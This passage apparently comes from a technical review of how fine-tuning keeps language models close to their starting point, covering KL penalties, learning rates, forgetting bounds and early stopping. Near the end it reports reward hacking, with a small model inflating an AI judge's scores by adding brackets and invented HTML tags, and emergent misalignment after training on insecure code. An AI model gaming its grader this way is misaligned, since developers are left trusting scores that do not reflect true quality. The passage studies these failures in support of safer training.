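The formula for the best policy under a penalty shows how quickly a moving reference weakens the tie to the starting point. Suppose each round of training reaches the best policy under the penalty, and the next round uses that policy as its reference. Each round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales them, so after $T$ rounds

$$\pi_T(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{T r(y)/\beta}$$

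This is the optimum for a fixed reference with coefficient $\beta/T$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=1$, the ratio cap is 2.7 after one round and 22,000 after ten, which is also the cap for a fixed reference with $\beta=0.1$. As the rounds continue, the policy approaches the one that maximises reward with no penalty.

Xiong and colleagues make the same argument. They compared the two choices on Gemma-1.1-it-7B over three rounds. The last column gives accuracy on MATH, which is harder than GSM8K.

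| Reference policy | KL coefficient | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model, before preference training | – | 77.5 | 46.1 |
| Fixed at the initial model | 0.1 | 79.9 | 48.0 |
| Updated every round | 0.01 | 81.7 | 50.1 |
| Updated every round | 0.1 | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| Updated every round | 0.5 | 82.8 | 49.7 |

Updating the reference gave clearly better results on the trained task, and the formula does not fully explain why. Three rounds at 0.5 correspond to a fixed coefficient of about 0.17, a tighter restraint than the 0.1 used with the fixed reference, yet the run with the updated reference did better. Training probably stopped short of the optimum in at least one of the two runs. Xiong and colleagues expect a fixed reference to be better at limiting forgetting on other tasks, but both of their tests are mathematics tests, so the experiment does not show whether it is.

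### Clipping alone under sparse rewards

*Target Policy Optimization* reports that GRPO collapsed without its KL penalty even though clipping was still in place. The task was to reverse sequences of two symbols, and the model, a two-layer transformer, received a reward only if the entire output was correct. Training drew eight attempts per prompt and made several passes over each batch, so clipping could act after the first update. Runs with the penalty used a coefficient of 0.04. The table gives the percentage of sequences with any mistake.

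| Sequence length | GRPO with penalty | GRPO without penalty | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.5 | 66.6 | 12.0 |
| 8 | 27.6 | 92.5 | 26.3 |
| 9 | 30.0 | over 95 | 90.6 |
| 10 | 50.4 | over 95 | over 95 |

Without the penalty, GRPO's error increased during training, so clipping was not enough to keep it stable. PPO, which relied on clipping, matched the penalised GRPO on the shorter sequences and failed on the longer ones. Whether a penalty is needed therefore depends on the rest of the algorithm and on how rarely the model succeeds. An untrained model reverses eight symbols correctly about once in 256 attempts, whereas a pretrained language model usually starts with some successes. This may be why *MiMo* and *Olmo 3* could drop their KL terms without instability.

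A further test, with 32 attempts per prompt, suggests how the penalty worked. Early in training, about 90% of groups contained no correct attempt. GRPO learns nothing from the rewards in such a group, because every attempt's reward equals the group's average. But discarding every group whose attempts all earned the same reward raised the final error from 6.3% to 29.7%. *Target Policy Optimization* suggests that after the informative groups had moved the model, the penalty on the other groups pulled it back towards the snapshot. The next batch came from a new snapshot, so this pull stabilized each round without tying the model to its initial state.

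## Small learning rates

A small learning rate is the first factor that Meng and colleagues credit with keeping SimPO models close to their starting point. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights, unlike clipping, which acts on the model's probabilities.

### How far the weights can move

Let $\theta_t$ be the list of all the model's weights after $t$ updates. Whatever direction the updates take, the distance from the start cannot exceed the length of the path:

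$$\|\theta_T-\theta_0\| \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\|$$

Because Adam scales each step by recent gradient sizes, a weight normally moves by no more than about the learning rate in one step. A sudden spike in its gradient after a long run of small gradients can move it about three times as far. One pass over about 61,000 preference pairs in batches of 128 takes 480 steps. At a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, those steps move each weight by roughly $2.4\times10^{-4}$ at most. If a typical weight has a size of 0.02, that is a change of about 1%.

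These small movements can add up across a whole model. If each of 7 billion weights moved by the full $2.4\times10^{-4}$, the total distance would be $2.4\times10^{-4}\times\sqrt{7\times10^9}$, or about 20. Lowering the learning rate to zero along a cosine curve roughly halves both figures.

A distance of 20 between the old and new weights limits the model's behaviour only if we know how much its outputs can change per unit of distance. If moving the weights by one unit never changed the log-probability of any response by more than $G$, no response could become more than $e^{20G}$ times as likely. To keep a one-in-a-million response below 1%, $G$ would have to be below about 0.46. The true value is probably far larger. If the gradient of the average log-probability per token has a length of 1, the gradient for a whole 200-token response has a length of 200. The bound is then 4,000 nats, which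 is too large to be a useful limit.

This worst case also assumes that every step points in the most harmful direction. A random change of length 20 would typically have a component of $2.4\times10^{-4}$ along any one direction, about 1/80,000 of its length. Training updates are not random, but the size of a weight change alone is still a weak guide to forgetting.

The path-length bound does not explain why a small learning rate should help when training continues until the model has learned the task, because halving the rate and doubling the number of steps leaves the bound unchanged.

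### Forgetting at equal training loss

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models with about 1 billion parameters each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on the preferred responses in Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations with an assistant. They trained each model at several constant learning rates until it began to overfit, and measured general ability as average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests of science and common sense. Every run lost some general ability, and among runs compared at the same training loss, those with higher learning rates lost more.

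Higher learning rates also changed the models' internal representations more. The vectors that represent the text at each layer vary mainly along a limited set of directions. Rofin and colleagues measured the average angle by which fine-tuning rotated these directions. At equal training loss, higher rates rotated them further, and most of the difference between rates appeared early in training.

To find out why, they examined points along each of the first 100 updates. The angle grew roughly in proportion to the distance covered, but the loss fell by less and less. Suppose a step of length $a$ lowers the loss by

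$$a - \tfrac12 h a^2$$

where $h$ is the curvature of the loss. With $h=1$, a step of 0.5 and a step of 1.5 both lower the loss by 0.375, because the longer step passes the minimum and climbs the other side. The two models have equal loss, but one has moved three times as far. This is how a high rate can lengthen the path to a given loss.

The same thing happened in a toy network with 100 features, which started with some features that its new task did not need. Large steps erased many of those features, while small steps kept them and still fitted the new data.

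The effect was weaker on a second dataset, Tülu 3, where forgetting rose quickly at the start and then stayed roughly level. Rofin and colleagues matched runs by their loss on the training data, not by their performance on unseen examples, so the experiment does not show which learning rate gives the best trade-off.

### Why longer pretraining can make a model fragile

In the example, raising the curvature has the same effect as lengthening the step. With $h=3$, a step of 0.5 overshoots the minimum, and a step one third as long would lower the loss by the same amount. Sharpness is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most, which is the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives. A given learning rate is therefore more disruptive when the starting point is sharper.

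Pretraining may determine how sharp the loss is at the starting point. In a valley with loss $\tfrac12hw^2$, where $h$ is the sharpness, a gradient step at rate $\eta$ changes $w$ to $(1-\eta h)w$. If $h$ exceeds $2/\eta$, each step lands farther from the bottom than the last, so gradient descent cannot settle there. In earlier experiments on neural networks, sharpness tended to rise during training until it reached about $2/\eta$. Developers usually lower the rate towards the end of pretraining, which raises this limit and lets the model settle in sharper regions. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has conclusively shown that language models follow this pattern.

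They propose it as an explanation for catastrophic overtraining, a term from *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). Springer and colleagues took checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B and fine-tuned each at its own best learning rate. The base model kept improving throughout pretraining, but after fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did about 3% worse on AlpacaEval and 2% worse on ARC than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model did not show this effect up to 3 trillion tokens.

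To test their explanation, Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness at successive checkpoints of five models by adding slight random noise to the weights and measuring the KL divergence between the predictions with and without it. For two of the models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, the learning rate was constant for most of pretraining and fell at the end. Their sharpness was flat while the rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate fell. Fine-tuning also began to cause much more forgetting in SmolLM3 at that point.

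This timing suggests that the falling rate matters more than the number of tokens, but a direct test did not confirm it. Rofin and colleagues continued SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps, once at a constant rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the second half. Sharpness was similar in both runs and seemed to decrease slightly. They suspect that the runs were too short or that the change of training data affected the result.

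Experiments by Springer and colleagues also don't fully fit the explanation. They pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. The models that had seen more tokens still lost more performance when given the same amount of random noise or fine-tuned at the same learning rate. Longer runs spend more steps at low learning rates, so the falling rate may still contribute, but the amount of pretraining could have its own effect.

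Their theory explains how that could happen in a two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ removes $\sigma^2$ from the loss. If random noise of variance $\gamma^2$ then disturbs every weight, the new feature also adds at least $2d\gamma^2\sigma$ to the loss, where $d$ is the width of the network. If $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.5, for example, a feature of strength 0.2 removes 0.04 from the loss but adds at least 0.1, so the disturbed network would have a lower loss without it. Longer pretraining adds weaker and weaker features, and eventually some that raise the disturbed network's loss in this way.

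Springer and colleagues prove that, in the linear network, penalising the squared distance from the pretrained network delays the point at which more pretraining becomes harmful, but worsens performance on the new task. In their experiments, smaller learning rates had the same two effects.

A rate that is safe for one model may therefore be too high for another. Developers can also reduce later forgetting by controlling sharpness during pretraining, as *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found. Sometimes the usual rate is too low. *Experiment 950*, a developers' log about an 8-billion-parameter model, describes a fine-tuning recipe that worked well for OLMo and Llama 3 but left this model poor at following instructions. A much higher learning rate fixed many of the problems, but the developers also corrected bugs in the chat template, so the log is weak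 evidence about the rate.

### A bound on forgetting per step

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, prove a bound that connects weights to outputs. They define forgetting at step $i$ as the rise in the model's loss on old data, $\Delta L_{\mathrm{old}}$. Let $\eta_i$ be the learning rate and $L_i$ the loss on the current training batch. For plain stochastic gradient descent, where each step is the learning rate times the batch's gradient, there are constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ such that

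$$\Delta L_{\mathrm{old}} \;\le\; C_1\,\eta_i\sqrt{L_i} \;+\; C_2\,\eta_i^2 L_i$$

When the learning rate is small, the first term dominates. The theorem assumes that the inputs and weights stay within fixed limits and that the network's activation functions have bounded first and second derivatives.

1. **Limit the network's derivatives.** By the chain rule, each derivative is a finite sum of products of bounded factors. Hence there are constants $M$, $G$ and $H$ that hold throughout training. $M$ limits how fast the network's raw token scores change with the weights, $G$ limits how fast any log-probability changes, and $H$ limits the curvature of any log-probability.

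2. **Limit the effect of one update.** Let $g$ be the batch's gradient, so the update has length $\eta_i\|g\|$. By Taylor's theorem, it changes any log-probability by at most $G\eta_i\|g\| + \tfrac12H\eta_i^2\|g\|^2$. Forgetting is an average of such changes, so it cannot exceed this amount.

3. **Limit the gradient by the loss.** For one token, let $p$ be the model's predicted probabilities and $q$ the target ones. The gradient's length is at most $M\|p-q\|$. Pinsker's inequality gives $\|p-q\|\le\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}$, and this KL divergence is at most the token's loss. An average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average, so for the whole batch $\|g\|\le M\sqrt{2L_i}$.

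Substituting the third result into the second gives the theorem, with $C_1=\sqrt2\,GM$ and $C_2=HM^2$. The theorem is essentially the path-length bound, with $G$ as the missing constant and the training loss limiting the length of each step.

The theorem limits the change in every log-probability, which also limits both KL divergences and the growth of rare behaviours. The limits apply to single tokens, however, so they add up over a long response. The theorem covers every input within the assumed range, whereas the penalty's guarantee covers only the prompts on which training computes the penalty.

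The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, a variant of Adam. The loss enters the proof only through the length of the gradient, which Adam largely divides out. A control experiment with Qwen3-4B fits this. Capping the gradient's length at 0.01 instead of 1 reduced forgetting only slightly, from an average drop of 9.6 points on general tests to 8.3.

The biggest obstacle is that Prashant and colleagues prove the constants exist but give no values for them, so a developer cannot use the theorem to rule out any amount of forgetting. The constants could be enormous because they involve products of bounds across dozens of layers. The total limit also grows with the number of steps, so it can be 1,000 times as large for 1,000 steps as for one.

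### A learning rate that follows the loss

Prashant and colleagues use the theorem to design a schedule called FINCH. Setting $\eta_i=\kappa/\sqrt{L_i}$, for a chosen constant $\kappa$, makes the first term of the bound the same at every step. Over $T$ steps, total forgetting is then at most proportional to $T\kappa$. In practice they use

$$\eta_i=\min\left(\frac{\eta_{\mathrm{base}}}{\sqrt{\bar L_i+\varepsilon}},\;\eta_{\max}\right)$$

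where $\bar L_i$ is a running average of recent batch losses, $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero and $\eta_{\max}$ is $5\times10^{-5}$. If the loss falls from 4 to 0.25, the learning rate rises fourfold unless it reaches the cap. The usual schedule does the reverse after a short warm-up, lowering the rate as training proceeds.

The theorem does not show that this schedule is better. A small step of gradient descent lowers the loss on the new task by about $\eta\|g\|^2$, while the first term of the theorem's bound on forgetting is $G\eta\|g\|$. A step with a larger gradient therefore makes more progress for the same bound on forgetting, which would favour large steps early on. If all the steps were tiny, changing the schedule would only change how fast the model moved along the same path. FINCH's advantage probably comes from avoiding overshoot in the early steps, where Rofin and colleagues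 saw representations rotate most. Prashant and colleagues do not claim that their bound is tight or that the schedule is optimal.

Their experiments are more persuasive. They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B on facts about 200 invented authors, university-level chemistry questions, and instructions in Galician, a language with little pretraining text. In the table, the first figure is the score on the new task, which for Galician is how often a judge model preferred the fine-tuned model's language to the original's, adjusted for ties. The figure in brackets is the average change in points on four general tests (HellaSwag, WinoGrande, MMLU and IFEval).

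| Model and task | Initial model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Small fixed rate | FINCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, new facts | 53.5 | 83.5 (−9.6) | 65.8 (−1.5) | 83.3 (+0.1) |
| Llama-3-8B, new facts | 52.8 | 83.3 (−9.0) | 69.5 (−1.4) | 84.3 (−1.2) |
| Qwen3-4B, chemistry | 29.2 | 62.5 (−10.9) | 56.7 (+0.6) | 65.0 (−1.6) |
| Llama-3-8B, chemistry | 38.3 | 55.8 (−9.6) | 51.7 (−0.1) | 56.7 (+1.7) |
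| Qwen3-4B, Galician | 50.0 | 89.0 (−14.3) | 77.5 (−0.7) | 90.0 (−2.4) |
| Llama-3-8B, Galician | 50.0 | 97.0 (−8.5) | 94.0 (−1.8) | 98.5 (−0.5) |

FINCH taught Qwen3-4B the new facts as well as ordinary fine-tuning did, with no average loss on the general tests. An explicit penalty on distance from the initial weights, with a coefficient of 0.001, also matched ordinary fine-tuning on the new facts but lost 5.4 points on the general tests. A low-rank adapter lost 7.4 points on the general tests.

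In the same setting, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on TruthfulQA still fell by 2.6 points under FINCH, compared with 13.9 under ordinary fine-tuning. Its stated confidence also became a worse guide to whether its answers were right. The Brier score, which measures this error, rose by 9.1 points under FINCH and by 14.7 under ordinary fine-tuning.

### The dispute over small fixed rates

The small fixed rate protected general abilities about as well as FINCH, with an average loss of less than one point across the six settings. But it scored 4.5 to 17.5 points lower on the new tasks.

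Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) had reached a more favourable conclusion in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*. They trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on MedCalc, a set of medical calculations with worked solutions, and chose the checkpoint that did best on the medical task. They measured general ability by the average score on tests of instruction following, mathematics and, for two of the models, coding.

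| Learning rate | Medical task | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| $1\times10^{-6}$ | 53.4 | 69.2 |

With the smaller rate, the model scored about 2 points lower on the medical task and 31 points higher on the general tests. Lin and colleagues note that many studies reporting severe forgetting had used rates of $5\times10^{-6}$ or $2\times10^{-5}$. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) still reports severe forgetting, with ordinary fine-tuning lowering general scores by an average of 33.2 points.

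Lin and colleagues also found that the higher rate did less damage on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. Rofin and colleagues used only tests of this kind, so their results may understate how much a high rate harms longer answers.

Lin and colleagues support their advice with a theorem. For a given improvement $\Delta$ on the new task, the rise in loss on old data is at most

$$k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2\lambda$$

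where $\lambda$ is the size of each step and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants that depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink only the second term, so the theorem allows some forgetting however small the rate is. Like the FINCH theorem, it gives no values for its constants. The proof also replaces ordinary gradient updates with a simpler rule that moves the model's probabilities part of the way towards the data's, and it assumes that each step has a small KL divergence.

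Prashant and colleagues object that the error in this approximation, which is proportional to the KL divergence of a step, builds up over training. They argue that a lower rate does not improve the bound because it needs more steps. This seems mistaken, because the KL divergence of a small step shrinks with the square of its length. Halving the rate cuts the error per step to a quarter and doubles the number of steps, so the total error halves. The objection applies better to their own bound, where halving $\kappa$ and doubling $T$ leaves the total unchanged.

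Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Prashant and colleagues chose the largest rate that kept average forgetting on validation tests below 2 points, but chose the other methods' settings by performance on the new task. If they took this rate from the same list they used for the other methods, it was at least $5\times10^{-6}$, which Lin and colleagues treat as large. Their training was also much shorter, and a small rate needs many updates to move the model far enough to learn a new task. They trained for at most 5 epochs, compared with 20 for Lin and colleagues, which is about 1,100 updates on the new facts compared with up to 12,600 on MedCalc.

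The tasks differed too. In MedCalc, the models already gave most tokens of the worked solutions a high probability, so they had only a few unfamiliar tokens to learn. Text in Galician and the names and life stories of invented authors contain much more that a model could not have predicted. Lin and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the largest safe step shrinks as the number of improbable tokens grows. This fits their results on a product-classification task. When the training examples contained only a label, a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ was about as safe as $10^{-6}$, but when the examples also contained reasoning, the higher rate caused more forgetting.

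Their additional remedy, which gives improbable tokens less weight in the loss, shows the same difference. On MedCalc at the higher learning rate, it raised the general-ability score from 38.1 to 50.2 and lowered the medical score by less than 2 points. When Prashant and colleagues tried it on the new facts, Qwen3-4B reached only 62.5%, probably because the improbable tokens were the facts the model needed to learn.

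A learning rate can also be too small, even with a large dataset. Lin and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a programming model, on 395,000 mathematics examples. A rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ gave the best trade-off, and a rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ limited the model's mathematics performance.

They also tested whether an explicit KL penalty would help beyond the choice of learning rate. Adding one to Qwen2.5-3B's training on MedCalc made almost no difference at $10^{-6}$ and gave little or no protection at $5\times10^{-6}$ or $2\times10^{-5}$. But its coefficient was only 0.001, so a divergence of 10 nats would have added 0.01 to the loss. The experiment shows that such a weak penalty cannot make up for a high learning rate, but a stronger one might have done better.

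## Early stopping and single epochs

A small learning rate limits how far each update moves a model, and a developer can also limit the number of updates. Early stopping ends a run before the loss reaches its minimum, usually because some measurement suggests that more training would do harm. A developer can instead fix the stopping point in advance by training for a single epoch (one pass over the data), as Meng and colleagues did with SimPO.

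### Early stopping as a squared penalty

In least squares, where a linear model is fitted by minimising its squared errors, early stopping acts much like a penalty for moving away from the starting weights. Along each principal direction the loss is a parabola, $\tfrac12\lambda(w-w^*)^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature and $w^*$ the best value. Gradient descent with very small steps moves $w$ towards $w^*$ at a speed proportional to the remaining distance. After time $t$, which is the learning rate times the number of steps, it has moved

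$$w(t)-w_0 = \big(1-e^{-\lambda t}\big)\,(w^*-w_0)$$

Now suppose that training runs to the end but the loss includes a penalty $\tfrac{1}{2t}(w-w_0)^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w-w_0 = \frac{\lambda t}{1+\lambda t}\,(w^*-w_0)$$

| $\lambda t$ | Share of the way moved, stopping at $t$ | Share of the way moved, penalty of strength $1/t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
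| 10 | 99.995% | 91% |

In every direction, the stopped model moves between 1 and 1.3 times as far as the penalised one. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, prove that the stopped model's expected squared error in the weights is at most 1.69 times the penalised model's. When each method uses its best setting, the bound falls to 1.22 for average error. The proof assumes that training starts from weights of zero, but moving the origin gives the same result for any start. *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2024) extends the equivalence to a setup closer to fine-tuning, a series of linear regression tasks that each start from the weights the last one produced.

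The two methods differ most in directions where the loss curves sharply. Ali and colleagues show that, in a direction with curvature $\lambda$, stopping at time $t$ gives exactly the same solution as a penalty of strength $\lambda/(e^{\lambda t}-1)$. This strength is about $0.95/t$ at $\lambda t = 0.1$, but less than $0.0005/t$ at $\lambda t = 10$. Early stopping therefore barely restrains the weights that the new data determines most strongly. Neither formula depends on which weights support the model's old abilities.

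### Why the theorem does not cover deep networks

The derivation assumes that the curvature stays fixed during training. In a deep network, the curvature changes as the weights move, and the loss can have many minima. If there is a shallow minimum near the start and a deeper one far away, gradient descent can settle in the near one and stay there however long it runs. A penalty of strength $1/t$ eventually becomes so weak that the far minimum is the better solution. Ali and colleagues mention an extension to losses that curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, but the losses of deep networks don't. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) also cautions that linear models give only limited insight into how neural networks train.

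A weaker result does hold for any smooth loss. With very small steps, gradient descent lowers the loss at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient. If the loss falls from $L_0$ to $L_t$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\|w(t)-w_0\| \;\le\; \sqrt{t\,(L_0-L_t)}$$

The same kind of bound holds for the minimum of the penalised loss, with $2t$ in place of $t$. A short run therefore keeps even a deep network's weights near their starting values. But the bound does not apply to Adam, and it limits the change in the weights rather than in the model's outputs.

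### The 2022 over-optimisation result

In an influential experiment, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared early stopping directly with a KL penalty. Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, examined how far a developer can train against an imperfect reward model before true quality falls. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to provide the "true" reward and trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against a proxy with PPO.

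The true reward rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With $d$ as the square root of the reverse KL divergence from the initial model, it followed

$$R = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The formula peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. Larger proxy models had a smaller $b$, so they allowed more training before the peak.

Gao and colleagues then added KL penalties of different strengths. At any given KL divergence, the true reward was the same with or without a penalty. The penalty's only effect on the true reward was to make it level off earlier, which they call "akin to early stopping". The penalty also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two, so they left it out of all their other experiments.

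They warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They also could not explain why PPO's built-in limit on each round of updates seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty. Still, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cited the experiment as evidence that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping at a KL threshold.

### Later tests of the result

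Later work confirmed that quality rises and then falls. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts with DPO, IPO and SLiC. The 2022 formula also fitted the models' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, although a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to it. By contrast, Gao and colleagues had found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

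The claim that a penalty adds nothing to early stopping has held up less well. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* trained Qwen 2.5 models against learned reward models and used early stopping in every run. The table gives win rates against reference answers, judged by GPT-4.1 Nano.

| Model size | Initial model | No penalty | KL penalty |
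|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

If a penalty were only a form of early stopping, the unpenalised runs should have done as well when stopped at the right time. They may have stopped at the wrong time, since the stopping rule relied on the win rate during training. The experiment also did not compare the models at equal KL divergence, so it does not directly contradict the 2022 curve. It does show that a developer using this stopping rule would have gained from a penalty.

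Whether the penalty helped depended on the reward. When a rule checked the answers on GSM8K, the penalty lowered the 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2% and made almost no difference to the 1.5-billion-parameter model. When a small language model judged the answers instead, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty and rose to 55.5% with one. The smaller model learned to get higher scores from the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. Its true accuracy peaked early while the judge's score kept rising, so stopping early could have helped only if someone was measuring true accuracy.

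### A stopping rule with a proof

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a stopping rule can prevent true reward from falling in tasks with finitely many states and actions. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. To get the policy's average reward, they multiply each frequency by the reward for that action and add the results, so every reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of frequencies.

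1. **Express the proxy's error as an angle.** Let $\theta$ be the largest possible angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's, after removing components that no change of policy can affect. If the angle is zero, both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

2. **Find when the true reward could fall.** Suppose an update moves the frequencies at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy. Some reward within $\theta$ of the proxy falls exactly when $\varphi+\theta$ exceeds 90°, or equivalently when $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$.

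3. **Turn this into a test.** The proxy's gain per unit of distance moved is $\cos\varphi$ times the length $\|R\|$ of the proxy vector. The rule therefore stops before the first update for which

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}} \;<\; \sin\theta\;\|R\|$$

4. **Show that this is the best place to stop.** If training follows the steepest path, the gain per unit of distance never increases. Once it drops below the threshold it stays there, so stopping at that point gives the highest guaranteed true reward of any point on the path.

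A single prompt with three responses, each starting with a probability of one third, illustrates the rule. The proxy rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0, and the true rewards are 0.8, 1 and 0, which gives an angle of about 22°. Steepest ascent first takes probability from the third response until none is left, giving probabilities of 56%, 44% and 0%. This raises the average true reward from 0.60 to 0.89. The next move would shift probability from the second response to the first and lower the true reward to 0.80. The proxy would gain only 0.14 per unit of distance, below the threshold of 0.28, so the rule stops the run before that move.

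The rule protects true reward, not closeness to the starting point. In the example, it allows the third response's probability to fall to zero, which makes the forward KL divergence infinite. With a perfect proxy, $\theta$ is zero and the rule allows training to continue to the optimum, however far away that is. The rule would not protect an ability that the true reward does not measure.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small grid worlds, random environments and decision trees, starting from policies that chose every action equally often. Without the rule, optimising the proxy eventually lowered the true reward in 19.3% of 30,400 runs. The rule prevented this every time, but it also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of environment. This is because it stops optimisation as soon as any reward within the angle could fall, even if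 most would still rise. Less reward was lost when the proxy was accurate.

A developer needs to know an upper limit on the angle. If the true angle exceeds the assumed limit, the rule may, in the worst case, do no better than unrestricted training. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating this limit from expert judgements or from how the proxy was learned. Even in small environments, they had to approximate the steepest path. Measuring the distance would be much harder for a language model because it has so many possible responses.

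### How much protection one epoch gives

A single epoch does not move a model a fixed distance from its starting point, because at the same batch size, ten times as much data means ten times as many updates. One epoch can also be too long. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, most runs with a weak restraint did best after about a quarter of an epoch, then got worse as their KL divergence grew. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) found that performance peaked after 30% to 40% of the data.

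Even a short epoch can damage a model's values. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained models on 5,400 examples of insecure code for one epoch of 43 updates. In some large models this caused emergent misalignment, meaning harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. Among the seven runs that showed the effect, the last checkpoint without a statistically significant change ranged from step 8 to step 36. For Qwen3-235B it was step 24 with one random seed and step 12 with another, so a stopping point that was safe for one seed would have been too late for the other.

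Repeated passes can also be harmless or even helpful. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained models on long worked solutions. They kept the number of updates at 51,200 and varied the number of distinct examples. The table shows average accuracy on two years of a mathematics competition and a graduate-level science test.

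| Epochs | Distinct examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Part of the gain came from learning to finish an answer. Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its answers after one epoch, compared with 89% after 32. For the same number of updates, repeating 200 examples also caused less forgetting than a single pass over a larger dataset, as measured by the drop in the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Kopiczko and colleagues leave open the question of why repetition works better. Kotha and Liang similarly found that their small models could be trained on the same fine-tuning data up to 64 times before they began to overfit.

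These results are evidence against treating the first epoch as a safe limit. How far the model moves depends on the number of updates, their size and the content of the data, and the number of epochs does not determine any of these.

### Choosing when to stop

The most readily available signal for when to stop is the reward or loss that training already computes, but it can keep improving after the model has stopped getting better. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 over about 15,000 reward calculations while the true reward stayed near zero, so the proxy's curve gave no indication that training should stop. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relationship between a model's win rate and either its training loss or its accuracy in ranking preference pairs.

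Stopping on the proxy loses little reward if the proxy levels off soon after the true reward peaks. *Critical-State RL* (2026) gives a toy example of this. Stopping on the true reward ended training at step 9 on average, with a reward of 0.560, while stopping on the proxy ended it at step 19, with a reward of 0.547. Continuing to step 60 lowered the reward to 0.449. The example assumes a particular proxy curve, so developers can't use it to predict whether a real proxy will level off in time.

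A validation score measures quality directly, but it has to be chosen carefully. In the experiments by Kopiczko and colleagues, the loss on held-out solutions rose while accuracy on the reasoning tests improved, so a developer who watched the loss would have stopped much too early. They suggest watching the share of tokens in the training solutions that the model predicts correctly, because the gains ended once that share approached 100%. This shows when the model has stopped improving at the new task, but it doesn't show when the model has begun to lose old abilities.

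Choosing a checkpoint by its test score also protects only what the test measures. Schreiber and Goldstein used a 240-prompt test of harmful dispositions, and the checkpoints they chose had learned 93% of the coding task on average. A test of coding skill alone would have favoured longer training. The dispositions test was still incomplete, since the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one under adversarial prompts.

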